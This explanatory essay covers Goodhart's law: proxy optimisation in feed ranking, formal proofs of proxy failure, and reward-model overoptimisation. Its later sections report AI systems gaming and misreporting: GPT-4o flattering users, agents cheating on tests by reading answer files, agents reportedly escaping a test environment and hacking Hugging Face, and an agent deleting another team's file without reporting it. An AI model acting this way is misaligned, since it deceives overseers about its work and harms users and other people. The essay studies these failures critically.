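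These are probably low estimates of what such changes could do, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Many participants also stopped answering surveys. Responses fell from 5,700 just before the election to 3,739 in January, though the researchers found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from the rest.

### Stated preferences are also a proxy

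Engagement is an uneven guide to what users want, so a company could instead ask them and rank posts by their answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets people choose which values their feed should express. The order of posts in the feeds they chose had no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds. Some of the researchers behind the X study say that people are good at telling whether a sample feed matches their values, but that doesn't show they would be better off after reading such a feed for a month.

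What people say they want depends on what they are asked. Milli and colleagues asked about one tweet at a time, but a person might like each of ten angry tweets from their own side and still dislike a feed made up only of such tweets. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants thought about the feed as a whole, including how varied and balanced it was. They also had to trade off qualities such as trustworthiness and relevance, which a yes-or-no question can't measure.

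The young adults' answers also reflected concerns about what other people should see. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't show what the young adults want for themselves. People may also describe the reader they would like to be, or one they think the researcher would approve of. Someone who asks for more foreign news and then scrolls past all of it may have been too tired to read it, in which case the company should trust their answer, or may never have wanted it, in which case the company should trust their behaviour.

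The echo-chamber problem is harder to solve by asking better questions, because some people may sincerely want to hear only from their own side. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matches a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He suspects many people would choose a more varied feed if they stopped to think about it, but says he has no data on this.

Another possibility, mentioned by Milli and colleagues, is to judge recommendations by whether users later return to the platform instead of by how long they stay. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the considered self decides whether to open the app. The method would work less well for somebody who opens the app out of habit or because of a notification.

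Nobody has yet tested how well any of these measures would work as a target for a whole platform. Apart from Kalra's, the experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of each platform's users, so writers had little reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect writers to become more constructive if platforms reward constructive posts. Some probably would, while others would learn which phrases a language model scores as compassionate and add them to the attacks they already write.

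Members of the Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps, according to its *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If enough people adopt them, researchers will be able to see how writers respond.

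## When maximising a proxy damages the goal: proofs and tests on AI models

Researchers who alter a feed can only estimate what its users want. In a mathematical model, researchers define the goal themselves, so they can prove when maximising a proxy will damage it. Each proof covers only the real cases that fit its assumptions.

### Leaving out part of the goal

Suppose a school divides 100 hours of teaching between a tested subject, which gets *a* hours, and everything else, which gets *b* hours. Each extra hour on either helps less than the one before, so we model the goal as √*a* + √*b*. The test covers only the first subject, so the proxy is √*a*.

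| Hours on the tested subject (a) | Hours on everything else (b) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Increasing time on the tested subject from 20 hours to 50 raises both numbers, because the school had been neglecting that subject. Beyond 50, each extra hour would do more good elsewhere, but the test results keep improving, so they don't reveal the problem.

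In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that otherwise the machine could give up a little of an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so it would not have settled.

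In the school example, the loss is large but limited, because b can't go below zero hours and the goal can't go below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result: the goal can fall below any given level, whichever incomplete proxy the person chose. The theorem requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much harm, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, in models where each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses up.

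Adding attributes to the proxy doesn't solve the problem if some are still missing. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community wellbeing. The goal is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers target only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can't go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each targeted attribute and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The researchers tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each eventually left the designers worse off than when they started.

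Designers can't list everything they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract, which never covers every situation because writing a complete one would be impossible or too expensive. Some contract terms are also too costly to enforce, just as engineers can't always turn what they want into a reward that a machine can learn from.

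### When large errors are common

A proxy can also cover the whole goal but measure it with error. As before, let the score be M = G + X, where G is the true value and X is an error unrelated to it. If the error is normally distributed, maximising the score still raises the true value, but by less than the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses other kinds of error.

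In the weak form of Goodhart's law, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true value among the top-scoring options, so optimising further is useless. In the strong form, a higher score among these options goes with a lower true value, so optimising further does harm.

The strong form can occur when the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that true values lie between 0 and 1, and that the chance of an error near x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^β. If all we know about an error is that it is at least x, we should expect it to exceed x by x/(β – 2). So among options that score at least m, those with a true value of g have an average score of

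m + (m – g)/(β – 2).

When the threshold m is 4 and β is 5, an option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and the options that pass have an average score of 5. A worthless option needs an error of at least 4, and those that pass have an average score of 5.33. Above the threshold, the worthless options therefore tend to score higher.

The error in this model is unrelated to the goal, so selecting for huge errors eventually amounts to choosing at random. As optimisation increases, the true value rises, then falls back to the average. Someone who optimises too hard therefore ends up no better or worse off than if they had never used the proxy.

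Maximising a proxy can do worse than that only if the proxy's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the most extreme errors, so the highest scores come from terrible options. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

They also give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, choosing a group smaller than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

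These figures don't apply to every proxy. In one of the paper's power-law examples, where the proxy is very accurate and true values also vary widely, the harm begins only when selection reaches around the top one in four million. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, the score becomes a better guide to true value as selection gets tougher. But people rarely know which case they are in, because that depends on extreme options that almost nobody has observed.

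El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms whose suggestions gradually changed what a user wanted. The test used to choose among them underestimated this effect. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true results, but the algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, had a true result of only 986. The best true result was 56,539. The researchers say such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that picking the algorithm with the best test score can give a very poor result even when test scores and true results correlate well.

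### Errors that depend on the goal

In real cases the error often does depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the two are unrelated and analysed two cases. In one, both follow a normal distribution, and the share of a high score that is real approaches

(V + C) / (V + E + 2C),

where V is the variance of the goal, E is the variance of the error and C is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together.

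If V is 4 and E is 1, the real share is 80% when C is zero. It falls to 71% when C is 1, because good options then tend to have errors that raise their scores. It rises to 100% when C is –1, because the proxy then understates good options, so an option has to be very good to score highly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the share is positive. Without this assumption, the share can be negative. If V is 1, E is 4 and C is –1.5, for example, the share is –25%, so each extra point on the proxy lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. Even normally distributed errors can make optimisation harmful if they are large and negatively correlated with the goal.

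In their other case, the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the true value is small. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls towards its minimum, which they count as the strong form of the law. It falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. Doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter with an exponent of 3, and to a sixteenth with an exponent of 5. So rarer extreme errors don't always make a proxy safer. These two worked cases are not a general theorem, but they show that knowing how large the errors are is not enough to judge whether a proxy is safe.

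### When to stop

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to get more. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designers want. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often training on a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares a side, and proxies that ranged from nearly right to badly wrong. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

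Their explanation is geometric. They describe each way of behaving by how often the program takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a many-sided shape. A reward is a direction in which to move through that shape. Training moves the program straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, and then it has to slide along that side.

A walker faces the same difficulty if she wants to go north but her compass points 60 degrees too far east. Every 100 metres she walks in the compass's direction still takes her 50 metres north. Then she meets a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to get further in the compass's direction is to follow the wall south-east. Every 100 metres along the wall takes her 26 metres further in that direction but also 71 metres south.

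The example also shows when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designers know the largest possible angle, θ, between the proxy's direction and the true one. Training should stop when

proxy gained per unit of movement < sin θ × the proxy's steepest possible gain.

The walker gains 100 metres in the direction her compass points for every 100 she walks in the open, but only 26 for every 100 along the wall. She should stop at the wall if her compass could be wrong by 60 degrees, because sin θ is then 0.87, which is more than 0.26. If it could be wrong by at most 10 degrees, sin θ is 0.17 and she can safely follow the wall.

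The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also stopped many training runs that would have gone on improving. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. The rule stops training as soon as going further would harm any one goal within the angle, even if most of the others would still gain. If the designers underestimate the angle, the rule may give no protection. Calculating how far behaviour has moved also takes a lot of computation in large systems, so designers would have to use approximations.

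### Testing reward models against a known goal

Companies that train chatbots can't ask a person to judge every answer, so they ask people to compare a limited number of answers and train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

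Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold model, so they could measure the goal and the proxy separately at every stage.

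One method of optimising was to generate n answers and keep the one the small model scored highest. The researchers measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α – βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, which are invented values, the results are:

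| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Generating about 43 answers works best here. With many more, the search mostly finds answers that the small model mistakenly scores too high. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so the larger searches tested its predictions. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula.

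Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings.

Ordinary noise can't explain a fall in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, however long they get.

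The experiment left out two problems. The gold model stood in for people, who may themselves reward an answer that only looks right. The language models of 2022 also couldn't deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the researchers warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Later studies found the same problem in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as the measure of the goal. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

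Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with a much larger gold model, of 70 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

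√(the smaller of K and log M),

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons.

According to this formula, a company that optimises harder without collecting more comparisons will soon stop gaining and may start to lose. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. The formula fitted the experiments well, although in some of them a simple logarithm fitted equally well. The proof assumes normally distributed true values, and the researchers have yet to test the formula with human judgements or by training a chatbot.

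Companies can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should help, but that each further improvement of the same size would take twice as many rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

The survey describes reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, as a structural instability of training on proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious about treating harm as inevitable. It notes that a proxy that always adds the same constant to the true reward is inaccurate but can be maximised safely, because it ranks every answer correctly. It also cites a 2025 analysis in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall,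 fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Karwowski and colleagues' figure of 19.3% is also evidence that a rise followed by a fall is common but not inevitable.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the new version praised almost any idea a user had and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

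OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

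Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It launched the model on the basis of the test results and user feedback, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check because it measured largely the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. A flattering model would do well on both. The testers, who used a different standard, were the only ones to notice a problem.

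OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The case resembles engagement ranking because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were real and OpenAI counted them correctly, but they didn't measure whether the advice was good for people. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o followed Gao and colleagues' curve, because OpenAI has not published measurements of the goal at different stages of training. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.

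### How often current agents cheat

AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own and can raise their scores in ways the models of 2022 could not. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

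In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often 20 models cheat when they act as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

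| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the others from InternetUA. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The range is so wide that frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. Google made both a model that rarely cheats and the model in the table that cheated most.

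Britain's AI Security Institute also tested agents for cheating on hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. These models are older than Astra and were given different tasks, so the gap between their rates and Astra's doesn't measure progress.

Cheating also makes agents look more capable than they are. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden actions and threats of failure, reduced the tendency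 to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that agents which cheat when little is at stake may behave worse when more is at stake. Research by Anthropic from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, provides some evidence for this. In it, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

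### Using several measures

Combining measures works well when their errors are independent. If the goal and a single measure's error vary equally, half of a high score reflects the goal. Averaging four such measures with independent errors cuts the error's variance to a quarter and raises that share to 80%.

Combining measures doesn't help with a mistake they all share, so a second measure is most useful when it covers something the first one misses. Four tests of the same school subject still leave out the other subjects, and OpenAI's user trial and its thumbs-up reward missed the same problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any proxy that omits part of the goal, however many attributes it includes. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures as a topic for future research, so their theorems don't yet support it. But Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which groups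 of reward models reduced over-optimisation.

### Limiting optimisation

The theorems support limits on optimisation more directly than any other remedy, but only for people who know something about the proxy's errors. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires a bound on how wrong the proxy could be. Aouad and colleagues' formula requires the amount of data, which a company knows, but it also assumes a particular kind of goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, whether a limit is needed depends on how common extreme errors are, and if errors are independent and normally distributed, a limit only reduces the gains.

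*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. The premise is reasonable for a new system whose errors nobody has studied. But not knowing where harm begins also makes it hard to choose the limit, and Karwowski and colleagues show that a cautious limit can sacrifice much of the possible improvement. The case for accepting that loss is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible.

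Developers often keep a trained model's behaviour close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, but this isn't guaranteed to protect the goal either. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that if extreme proxy rewards are common enough, some behaviour will always have a very high proxy score, a small KL divergence and a low true reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain on the proxy is a gain for the goal if the machine leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was and the proxy values the remaining ones correctly. The school could keep the omitted attributes unchanged by teaching the tested subject better without taking hours from anything else. This is much harder for an AI system, which would have to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

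### Separate audits

Several of the remedies depend on an audit, but no theorem here proves that an audit will catch a problem. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement or another expensive check on the true reward to estimate how wrong a proxy is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep an incomplete proxy useful by watching the results and changing the proxy in time.

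When the school spends 20 hours on the tested subject, one more hour adds 0.11 to the goal and taking that hour from the rest subtracts 0.06, so the test is a good target for now. At 50 hours the gain equals the loss, and the school should stop moving hours to the tested subject. In general, this approach works only if the machine does not waste resources, it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and people keep the power to change its objective. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off at once.

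The experiments give good reason to use audits. In Kouremetis's audit, more than a third of the passes involved cheating, which the pass rate alone could not have shown. Asking the models is a poor substitute, because in the AI Security Institute's experiments they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. An audit also has to be kept out of training, or it becomes another target. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, though developers who compete for a low cheating rate may still find ways to improve the number without improving the behaviour.

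### Staying uncertain about the goal

Designers can train a system to do reasonably well under every goal that the proxy might stand for. Karwowski and colleagues derive a method for doing this when the true reward lies within a known angle of the proxy. The method finds the behaviour whose worst result across all the possible rewards is best. It is more flexible than stopping training early because it can choose any behaviour, not just one that training passed through.

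The theorem supports this only if the true goal is among the possibilities considered. A school that is unsure how much weight to give reading and arithmetic will be careful with both, but it may still cut music if music isn't on its list of possible goals. The designers also have to decide how wide a range of goals to protect. Karwowski and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate of the goal and collecting more information when uncertainty about it begins to affect what the system should do, but they explored this only briefly.
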